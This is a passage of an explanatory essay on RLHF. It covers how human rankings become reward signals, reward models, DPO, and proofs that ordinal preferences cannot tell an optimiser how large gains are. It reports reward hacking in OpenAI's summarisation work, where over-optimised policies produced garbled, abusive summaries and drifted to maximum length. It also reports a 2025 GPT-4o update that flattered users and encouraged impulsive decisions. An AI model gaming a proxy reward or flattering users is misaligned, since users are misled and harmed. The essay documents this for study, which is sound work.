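# Rankings and ratings as training signals: what human preference judgements can and cannot tell an optimiser

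## How do human judgements become something a machine can optimise?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer. People say which outputs they prefer, and developers train a model to predict those preferences by giving each output a score. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017, using simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI applied it to summaries in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, and it became widely known when ChatGPT was released later that year.

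Most of the judgements are comparisons, which give the order of two options but not the distance between them. The training procedure needs numbers, so preferences have to be converted into quantities. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea that this is possible from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures, to Frank Ramsey's work on probability in 1931. The paper lists this idea as an assumption of the whole method, and one that the social sciences have never settled.

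### From the rater's screen to a dataset

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user, athletic and living in San Jose, who asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. In one of the paper's summaries of the post, the question is whether 28 is too old to start. In another, it is whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA", which garbles the original. A rater sees the post and the two summaries and picks the better one. Suppose the rater picks the first.

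The dataset then gains one row with the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. The row doesn't record how close the decision was or the reason for it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on this project, reports more than 64,000 such comparisons. About 80 contractors supplied the judgements. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. In an earlier project, its labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought average, and the models trained on those ratings had produced similar summaries.

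Developers also collect judgements in other formats, such as rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers each ranked four to nine answers to a prompt to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking share many of the same answers, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes most of the other formats.

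| Format | What the rater does | What the record holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | The order of two answers | OpenAI's summaries |
| Full ranking | Puts several answers in order | The order of every pair among them | InstructGPT, four to nine answers |
| Graded comparison | Picks an answer and marks how strongly | An order and a rough strength | Five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better" |
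| Thumbs up or down | Approves or disapproves of one answer | One verdict, with no rival answer | Buttons under a chatbot's reply |
| Numerical score | Grades one answer | A number for that answer | 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) |

Much of the extra detail in graded comparisons and ratings is discarded before training. Some early work on language models used an eight-point comparison scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each judgement to a plain "A" or "B" for training. Scores can also be reduced to pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings, the highest-rated answer to each prompt was paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Ouyang and colleagues collected quality ratings from 1 to 7, but used them to evaluate finished models and trained on the rankings.

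### What the numbers mean

In "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement" (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed testing what a set of numbers means by asking which transformations preserve the information in them.

Three cups are at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius. Someone who knows only their order of warmth could number them 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 50, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. Stevens called such a scale ordinal. Celsius is an interval scale, so its readings can be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit, which gives 50, 68 and 104. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). But 40 is twice 20, while 104 is only about one and a half times 68, so ratios of the readings have no meaning. They are meaningful only on a scale with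 a true zero, such as Kelvin, where readings can be multiplied by a positive constant but not shifted. Stevens called this a ratio scale. In kelvins the hottest cup is about 7% hotter than the middle one.

The rater's choice between the two gymnastics summaries is an ordinal judgement, which only ranks them. Scores of 3, 4 and 6 are cardinal if the differences between them also carry meaning, as on an interval scale, where the step from 4 to 6 is worth twice the step from 3 to 4. Showing people a numerical scale does not guarantee cardinal judgements, because that depends on how they use the numbers.

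### The reward model

The next stage uses raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and answer. Raters did not supply these scores, so the model has to learn them from the raters' choices.

The raters also contradict one another. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A rule that treated each choice as a fact about which answer is better would soon run into conflicts, and for this reason the standard approach treats a choice as partly a matter of chance. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes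 each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It equals one half when the scores are level and approaches 1 as A pulls ahead. Solved for the difference, it reads

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

If 73% of raters choose the first gymnastics summary, the difference in scores is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0. An even split gives 0, a win rate of 90% gives 2.2, and 99% gives 4.6. Only differences matter, so scores of 1 and 0 fit the raters' choices exactly as well as 101 and 100. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero by convention, and they shifted all scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

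Fitting the model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each row, the training loss is −ln P(chosen beats rejected). If the two scores start equal, P is one half and the loss is 0.69. A training step raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other with a force proportional to 1 − P, so choices the model already predicts well have little effect. In the 73% case, the scores stop moving at a difference of 1.0, because the opposing forces are then equal in total. Each of the 73 choices for the first summary pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and each of the 27 choices for the second pushes them together with a force of 0.73.

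In practice, a pair is rarely rated by a hundred people, so the reward model has to combine evidence from similar answers to different prompts. This works moderately well. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

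The choices used to train the reward model are ordinal, but the differences between its scores are meaningful. In Stevens's terms, adding a constant to every score is permissible, but stretching the scores would change the predicted win rates. The differences come from how often people chose each option and from the assumption, which many researchers doubt, that choice frequencies follow the logistic curve.

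### Training the policy

The model that users will meet, which the field calls the policy, starts as a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. It writes a summary of the gymnastics post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. OpenAI repeated this for a million summaries. The quantity that training maximises, leaving aside refinements, is the average over prompts x and answers y of

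r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from that model. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before incurs a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so practitioners call this a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added a further term for predicting ordinary text, because training on the reward alone had weakened some of the model's earlier skills.

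The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements and was fitted to a limited range of summaries. OpenAI tested how far the model could be trusted by training policies with progressively weaker penalties and showing the results to people. The best summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of the human-written ones. Beyond that point, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and the summary of the gymnastics post became "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by abuse. A milder effect appeared even at sensible settings. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies drifted to the maximum length allowed. When the researchers controlled for length, their larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%.

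Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the quantity above has a known form: it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the score gives β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers share a prompt, so the policy is the only unknown in the probability that A beats B. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With β at 0.1, the score difference of 1.0 from the example corresponds to a policy in which the odds of the first summary against the second are about 22,000 times what they were (e^10). DPO has fewer components, as Lambert notes, and many openly released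 models used it from late 2023. Like a reward model, it infers the distances between scores from choice frequencies.

### Why comparisons came first

A developer could ask raters for scores from 1 to 7 and train a model to predict them directly. The field chose comparisons instead, largely to make the raters' task easier. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2017 that people find it easier to compare two clips of behaviour than to score each one consistently, and early tests gave this some support. Lambert offers a more general intuition, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. This is a reason to ask people for judgements rather than written answers, but it applies to scores as well as comparisons.

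Speed also shaped the format. The first work on language models had raters pick the best of four outputs. According to Lambert and colleagues, the summarisation project then changed to pairs, and InstructGPT returned to larger sets to gather comparisons faster. The last reason is that raters use scales differently. If one rater's 5 is another's 6, their scores cannot be combined without some correction, but a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree that the first summary is better. These are good reasons to expect cheaper and cleaner data, but they do not establish whether a ranking alone is enough for the optimiser.

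### What laboratories collect now

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers often use programs that check whether the answer is right. For many other tasks, they use AI judges. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model reads two answers and selects the one that better fits a written principle, and its choices are then used in the same way as human comparisons. Since late 2024, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an AI judge marks one by one. According to Lambert, the final reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek R1 combined checkable reasoning problems with reward models of general preference.

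Price explains part of the shift. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, and AI data is the reverse. Several studies have found that the best results come from sending hard cases to people and the rest to a model.

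The large laboratories still pay for human judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection is the long-established task of choosing between answers. NVIDIA has combined human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback for its Nemotron models. According to Lambert, the leading companies regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the proportions of human and AI judgement in their newest models are not public.

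OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full description of how such signals combine, because one combination went wrong. The company's models first learn from ideal responses written by people or by existing models. They then go through reinforcement learning on a weighted set of rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that had kept this behaviour in check. Before the launch, a small group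 of users had seemed to like the model, based on measures that included their thumbs ratings and their choices in side-by-side comparisons, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that it felt slightly off.

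## What does an optimiser need that a ranking leaves out?

An optimiser needs only a ranking to choose the best answer to a single prompt. If raters rank answer A above B and C, the optimiser returns A, whether A is slightly or vastly better. But a policy answers millions of prompts with a single set of weights, and a change that improves some answers can worsen others. To choose between two policies that do better on different prompts, the optimiser has to add up the gains and losses, which requires knowing their sizes, and a ranking doesn't include them.

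The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of why knowing only the order of outcomes isn't enough to compare averages. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, which would still be the highest of the four. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better, although nobody's preferences had changed. RLHF has the same problem because it maximises an average over prompts.

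Even for a single prompt, a ranking can provide too little information if the result of an answer is uncertain. Suppose a coding agent can choose between two patches. One will certainly fix half of a bug, and the other has a 50% chance of fixing all of it and a 50% chance of breaking the program. People rank a full fix above a half fix and a half fix above a broken program, but the agent can't tell from that ranking which patch it should apply.

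### Why more comparisons do not help

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical error in a medical answer, which is worth 100 units of utility. Model B improves the style of the other two answers, which is worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins on two of the three prompts, but Model A adds far more utility, 100 units to 0.4. A dataset of comparisons would contain one row in A's favour and two in B's, with nothing to mark the medical row as more important.

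Their Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. Suppose a training algorithm learns only from records of which of two answers to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, however many records it has, it cannot output the most preferred model for every possible set of feasible models and every preference over models. They consider only preferences that rank any two models, contain no cycles, have no sudden jumps, and rank two models the same way after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The preferences are those of one party, the developer, so the result does not depend on people disagreeing.

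The proof needs only two models and two prompts. One model is better on the first prompt and the other is better on the second. For one developer, the gain on the first prompt is worth 100 and the gain on the second is worth 0.2. For another developer, the values are reversed. Both agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm therefore has to return the same model to both, and one of them receives the worse model. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the datasets would still be identical. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and even unlimited comparisons wouldn't determine how much each gain is worth to a developer.

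Whitfill and Slocum also work out exactly how much the optimiser needs to know. Two sets of scores, r₁ and r₂, produce the same preferences over models if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive constant a and some constant b(x) for each prompt x. The constant for a prompt is harmless because every policy has to answer that prompt, so adding 50 to the score of every possible answer raises all policies equally. The multiplier a has to be the same for all prompts. In Stevens's terms, the optimiser needs an interval scale on which each prompt may have its own zero but all prompts share one unit. It never has to know whether a good medical answer is better than a good poem. It does have to know whether the gap between a good and a bad medical answer is larger than the gap between a good and a bad poem.

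A ranking would be enough if training could produce a model that gives the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum assume that it usually can't. The feasible models are those that the network's weights can represent and that stay close to the pretrained model. The KL penalty has the same effect as a limit on the distance from the pretrained model.

To test whether prompts compete, they followed 100 validation samples through a DPO run. The average loss fell as expected, but 27% of the samples ended with a higher loss than they started with. In DPO the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so the two answers start with equal implied scores. A higher loss at the end therefore means the policy has moved towards the answer the rater rejected.

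Whitfill and Slocum conclude that ordinary preference training makes trade-offs between prompts without information about which trade-offs are worth making. Their result is consistent with that conclusion, but disagreement among raters could also explain part of it. The InstructGPT labellers often disagreed, so such a validation set probably contains choices that most raters would reverse. A policy that learned the majority's preferences would have a higher loss on those samples without being worse. The experiment also measured changes in the probabilities the policy assigned to two recorded answers, which are only loosely related to the quality of the answers it would write itself.

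### Prompts as voters

Theorem 4.1 shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong model, but not how much worse that model can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, use voting theory to measure this loss. In their analogy, each query is a voter and the candidates are the strategies a model could use to answer it, such as replying directly or working through the problem and checking each step. The voters rank the strategies differently only because different strategies suit different queries, so one rater with consistent tastes could have supplied all the rankings.

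The Borda count is the voting rule that matters most here. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. With three candidates, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. Zhao and colleagues build on a 2023 finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count.

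Their example has three queries, three strategies and a model that cannot tell the queries apart, so the model has to use one strategy for all of them. With the two free parameters set to 0.1 and 0.5, the utilities are as follows.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Borda points | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
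| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2.3 |

The Borda count selects strategy A, although strategy C has the highest total utility. Voting theorists would call C a compromise candidate. It is not the best choice for any query, but it is almost as good as A on the first two and much better than A on the third.

Replacing the Borda count with another rule would not solve the problem. If C's utilities fall to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, all three rankings stay the same, but C's total drops to 1.7 and A becomes the best strategy. A rule that chose C in the original case would wrongly choose it again here, because its input is the same.

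Choosing A in the original case loses little, since 2.3 is only 1.15 times 2. In 2006, Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion, which measures how large such losses can get. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, define the distortion of a voting rule as the largest possible ratio between the total utility of the best option and that of the option the rule selects. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while a rule with a distortion of 10 sometimes obtains only a tenth of the available utility. If the rankings in the table stay fixed, and every query's best strategy is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, C's total can come arbitrarily close to 3. Choosing A can then lose a factor of up to 1.5. With more candidates and other rankings, the losses can be much larger.

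### How large the loss can become

Zhao and colleagues use a simplified picture of training to extend the argument from one small example to language models in general. In this picture, a pretrained model already contains a fixed set of strategies. The model forms an internal representation of each query, and that representation determines which strategy it uses, or the probability of using each one. Later training changes only how queries are matched to strategies. The model has far fewer representations and strategies than there are possible queries, so it has to treat many queries alike.

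The researchers give several reasons to think that training mostly redirects existing abilities. Models improve by imitating examples of reasoning even when the examples contain mistakes, reinforcement learning on a single problem can work well, and behaviours typical of reasoning models appear before such training. They acknowledge that this is still debated. Their account would not cover a training method that taught entirely new strategies.

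Within it, they prove in Theorem 3.3 that for any pretrained model with m strategies and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, there is a utility function for which the best achievable average utility is higher than the algorithm's result by a factor of at least order √m. This bound is a fixed multiple of √m, so a hundred times as many strategies makes it ten times as large. It holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, error-free comparisons during training. It also holds if the utilities of all strategies sum to 1 for every query, so it does not depend on some queries being worth more than others overall.

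The proof uses a case in which the rankings do not show where the choice of strategy matters. There are 100 strategies, and the queries fall into ten equal groups that the model's representations cannot separate. In each group, a different strategy ranks first, and the other 99 follow in a fixed order. The algorithm receives all these rankings and produces a routing. In the simplest version, the model has one representation for all queries, so it uses each strategy with a fixed probability, whatever the query. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one group's top strategy is used no more than 10% of the time.

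Now suppose the choice of strategy matters only in that group, where the top strategy is worth nearly 1 and the others nearly nothing. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01. A model that always used the neglected strategy would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.109. The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.019, about a sixth as much. The algorithm could not have detected this from the rankings, because a query for which only one strategy works can have exactly the same ranking as a query for which all strategies are nearly equal.

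The theorem guarantees a bad case for every algorithm, but it doesn't establish how often such cases occur. The bad case depends on how the algorithm responds to the rankings and on the model's inability to tell queries apart. In the general version of the bound, the factor shrinks to a constant if the model has a separate representation for each query, because the model can then use the top-ranked strategy every time. A larger model has more strategies, which increases the bound, but it can also distinguish more queries, which eventually removes it.

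Zhao and colleagues mention two kinds of information that could reduce the loss. A few numerical scores would be enough to keep distortion low, and errors in people's choices could reveal how strong their preferences are if the two were related in a known way.

### The case of backtracking

Developers have made most of their recent progress on models' reasoning by training them on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhao and colleagues think compromise candidates help explain why training on preferences achieved less. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model questions a step it has already taken and sometimes tries another route. Backtracking makes answers longer and is often unnecessary, but it occasionally rescues a solution.

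Comparisons could count against a backtracking strategy even when it solves more problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct strategy solves 80 of 100 problems, and a backtracking strategy solves the same 80 and ten more. Raters slightly prefer the direct answer when both are right, and strongly prefer the right answer when only one is. Leaving aside the ten problems that neither solves, the direct strategy wins 80 comparisons to ten. But if each correct answer scores 1, with an extra 0.05 for brevity when it is direct, backtracking scores 90 in total and the direct strategy 84.

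This matters only if the model cannot restrict backtracking to the problems that need it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues examined answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to ten reasoning problems. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify each instance of backtracking, lightly checked the results by hand, and found that the great majority of instances corrected no error. They argue that R1 had learned to be cautious in general because it could not detect when caution was necessary.

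They then tested whether raters would discourage backtracking. They took 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, LiveBench and MATH, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each question. From the correct answers to each question, they selected one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro stood in for a human annotator and chose between them. It received either standard instructions, modelled on those for the InstructGPT labellers, or a short request to pick the better response. The main comparison paired the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking answer. A second version used the shortest answer of each kind, to reduce the influence of length.

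| Benchmark | Instructions | Direct answer preferred | Backtracking preferred | Direct answer preferred, shortest of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Standard | 52% | 41% | 56% |
| LiveBench | Short | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| MATH | Standard | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| MATH | Short | 94% | 6% | 78% |

The simulated annotator preferred the direct answer in every version. The margin on MATH was wide, and it narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers reduced the difference in length. The 52% to 41% split on LiveBench is weak evidence, since chance could easily produce it with 50 questions or fewer.

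The annotator was a language model, and people may react differently to an answer that backtracks. The experiment also left out all the questions on which only the backtracking answer was right, which are the ones where backtracking is useful. It therefore confirms that backtracking tends to lose when it is not needed, but does not measure its total benefit on the questions left out. The researchers did not train a model on the simulated choices, so the claim that preference training suppresses backtracking remains an inference from the annotator's preferences.

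If raters penalise backtracking, a developer could tell them not to. Zhao and colleagues point out that this works only when the developer already knows which habits are valuable. That is hardest to know for tasks such as research reports, travel plans and creative writing, where no program can check the result and nobody has a full list of good habits.

### Comparisons between lotteries

Rankings are less limited than these results may suggest, because people can also rank gambles. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed using gambles to measure utility, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the idea into a theorem.

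The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking does not show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, one offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and varies the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1, or 0.75, and so is Bangkok. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is also three quarters of the way up.

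In each question of this procedure, a person only chooses the better of two options, but the answers together establish how far apart options are in value. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range of odds would locate the point of indifference to within about one part in a thousand. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain conditions, much like those in Theorem 4.1, the resulting utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Ordinary preference data therefore lacks this information because raters compare only sure outcomes.

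*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. It analyses how much different kinds of feedback reveal about the reward function when an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. The paper proposes that feedback is good enough for a task if all the reward functions that fit it lead to the same result on that task, even if the feedback cannot identify the true one.

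Preferences between lotteries over whole courses of action pass this test when the task is to find the best policy in a given environment. They leave open only the overall scale of the rewards, the rewards for situations the agent can never reach, and adjustments that add the same amount to every course of action. None of these changes which policy is best. Error-free comparisons between individual courses of action, rather than lotteries over them, show only their order, which is not enough when the environment involves chance, as with the two patches for the coding agent. Most of the other kinds of feedback Skalse and colleagues examined, including demonstrations by an expert, are enough for this task.

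Lotteries between answers to the same prompt would not solve the problem of competing prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the two developers agree about all such lotteries and all sure answers. These lotteries can show that one medical answer lies three quarters of the way from a worse answer to a better one, but utility on each prompt is still measured in its own unit. To connect the units, a rater has to compare changes on different prompts. For instance, the rater could choose between a certain improvement in style on one prompt and a small chance of fixing the medical error on another. If the style improvement has a utility of 0.2 and the medical fix a utility of 100, the rater would be indifferent when that chance was 0.2/100, or 1 in 500.

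Raters probably could not judge such small chances reliably. Developers could instead ask them to compare whole models, which avoids gambles, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such comparison might take a person weeks.

Economists have also disputed what utilities derived from lotteries mean. The traveller may demand a 3/4 chance of Cardiff because they like Bangkok very much or because they dislike gambling. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing these numbers with utility in situations without risk, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Other writers have questioned whether numbers derived from risky choices should guide riskless ones.

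The objection is weaker for a developer choosing between policies than for a government adding up the welfare of its citizens. A policy receives an unpredictable stream of prompts, so choosing between two policies means choosing between lotteries. If the developer's preferences between policies satisfy the four conditions, then there are scores whose average ranks the policies correctly. The optimiser needs those scores, whether or not they also measure how strongly anyone feels about an answer.

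### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Distortion describes the worst case, which may be rare. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) calls the usual measure arguably too conservative and studies expected results instead. It assumes that each voter's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution.

If there are only two options, choosing the one most voters prefer then gives the highest expected total utility, whatever the distribution. Let h be the expected value of the higher of two draws and l the expected value of the lower. An option preferred by k of n voters has an expected total of kh + (n − k)l, which rises with k. In the example with the medical error, model B wins on two prompts and has an expected total of 2h + l, against h + 2l for model A. Someone who knew only the wins, and had no reason to think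 any prompt mattered more than another, would be right to choose B. The choice looks absurd because anyone who reads the prompts can see that the medical one matters more.

For more than two options, Gonczarowski and colleagues start from Boutilier and colleagues' result that the best rule gives each place in a ranking the expected utility of the option in that place. If utilities are drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the highest of three averages 0.75, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. These values are equally spaced, as Borda points are, so the Borda count is the best rule in this case. In the table of three strategies, the values give A an expected total of 1.75 and C an expected total of 1.5. The Borda count therefore chose the strategy with the higher expected total, A, although C happened to have the higher actual total.

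The best rule changes with the distribution. If most options are nearly worthless and a few are very valuable, first place should earn almost all the points. But the distribution cannot be identified from a ranking, so Gonczarowski and colleagues designed binomial voting, a rule that doesn't require knowing it. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 with a median of 0.5, binomial voting always achieves at least a quarter of the expected utility of the best rule for their distribution. With three options it awards 7, 4 and 1 points, which again are equally spaced, so it would also have chosen A.

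Caragiannis and Fehrs also draw utilities at random, but they find a distribution for which every voting rule does badly on average. With 3,000 voters and 100 options, for example, each voter values each option at 1 with a probability of 1 in 300,000 and at 0 otherwise. That gives an average of one nonzero value across the whole electorate. There is at least a 63% chance that some option has value, so always choosing the best option would yield at least 0.63 on average. But the voters have to rank all the options, and they order equally good ones at random. A first place that reflects a real preference therefore looks the same as the thousands assigned at random, and no voting rule can average more than 0.04. Picking an option at random averages 0.01, which is within a constant factor of the best that any rule can do.

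If utilities are instead spread evenly over an interval of non-negative numbers, Caragiannis and Fehrs show that even a random choice obtains at least half of the best possible average. So a ranking loses most when value is rare and concentrated, and little when it is spread widely. Part of the loss in the extreme case comes from forcing people to choose. If voters could declare a tie, the single voter with a real preference would stand out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters in AI training record a tie unless one response is significantly better, but they expect this to help only for a narrow range of tasks, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails.

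Having many voters can also help. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, the Borda count and several other voting rules often find the option with the highest total utility or one close to it. This kind of result does not apply to the extreme case of Caragiannis and Fehrs, because value becomes rarer there as the number of voters grows, so adding voters never averages out the noise.

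AI training uses very many prompts, which favours Pivato's conclusion, but how far it applies depends on how value is distributed across those prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay judgements, which are mostly about ordinary chatbot conversations, most differences are small and few are extreme. This suggests that stakes as unequal as 100 and 0.2 are uncommon in everyday use, although a sample of everyday conversations would contain few medical emergencies.

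The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Majority choice is the best bet only if the prompts on which a policy wins matter, on average, as much as those on which it loses. Training can easily break this condition, for example by making thousands of routine answers slightly more pleasant in tone while making a few answers about drug doses less accurate. Comparisons would then favour the new policy by a wide margin, and adding more prompts of the same kinds would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

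## Can preference strength be inferred from how often people choose one option?

The impossibility results above assume that raters always choose the better answer, but real raters are less consistent. One person may choose differently between the same two answers on different days, and two people with the same standards may notice different flaws. If raters are less consistent when two answers are close in value, then how often they choose one answer gives some information about how much better it is. An answer that wins 55% of the time is probably a little better than the alternative, and one that wins 95% of the time is probably much better.

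This would invalidate the proof about two developers who value the same pair of improvements at 100 and 0.2, in opposite orders. Their datasets were identical only because the comparisons contained no mistakes. If raters made more mistakes on the improvement worth 0.2, the two datasets would have different win rates, and an algorithm could tell the developers apart.

### From win rates to distances

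The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed this idea in 1927. In Thurstone's model, the impression an option makes varies from moment to moment around an average, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). The person chooses whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the averages are μ(A) and μ(B), and the difference between the two impressions has standard deviation s, then

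P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Running the formula backwards turns a win rate into a distance, measured in units of s.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same reasoning with a different kind of noise. If the random part of each impression has a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is longer than its lower one, then the difference between two impressions has a logistic distribution.

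| Win rate | Distance in Thurstone's model | Distance in the Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.9 |

The two columns use different units, so only the ratios within each column are comparable. A 99.9% win rate implies a distance 5.0 times that of a 73% win rate in Thurstone's model and 6.9 times in the Bradley-Terry model. The models make similar predictions in the middle of the range. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 88%. A researcher would need several thousand independent judgements of A against C to detect that difference.

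Both models leave the zero arbitrary and recover differences in utility only relative to the noise. The fitted distance is the difference in utility divided by the noise scale, s, so an optimiser can use it to trade one prompt against another only if s is the same on every prompt. In an invented example, a medical correction adds 100 units of utility, but raters are unsure about medicine, so the logistic noise has a scale of 50. The fitted distance is 2, and the correction wins 88% of the time. A stylistic improvement that adds 0.2 units, judged with a noise scale of 0.05, has a fitted distance of 4 and wins 98% of the time. The reward model would then assign the stylistic improvement twice the reward gain of the correction.

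### A guarantee and its conditions

If win rates depend in a known way on the difference in reward between two options, comparisons can replace numerical rewards without making learning much harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* for an agent that learns through repeated attempts at a task. A person compares two attempts and prefers the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the attempts' hidden rewards and σ is a known function, such as the logistic function.

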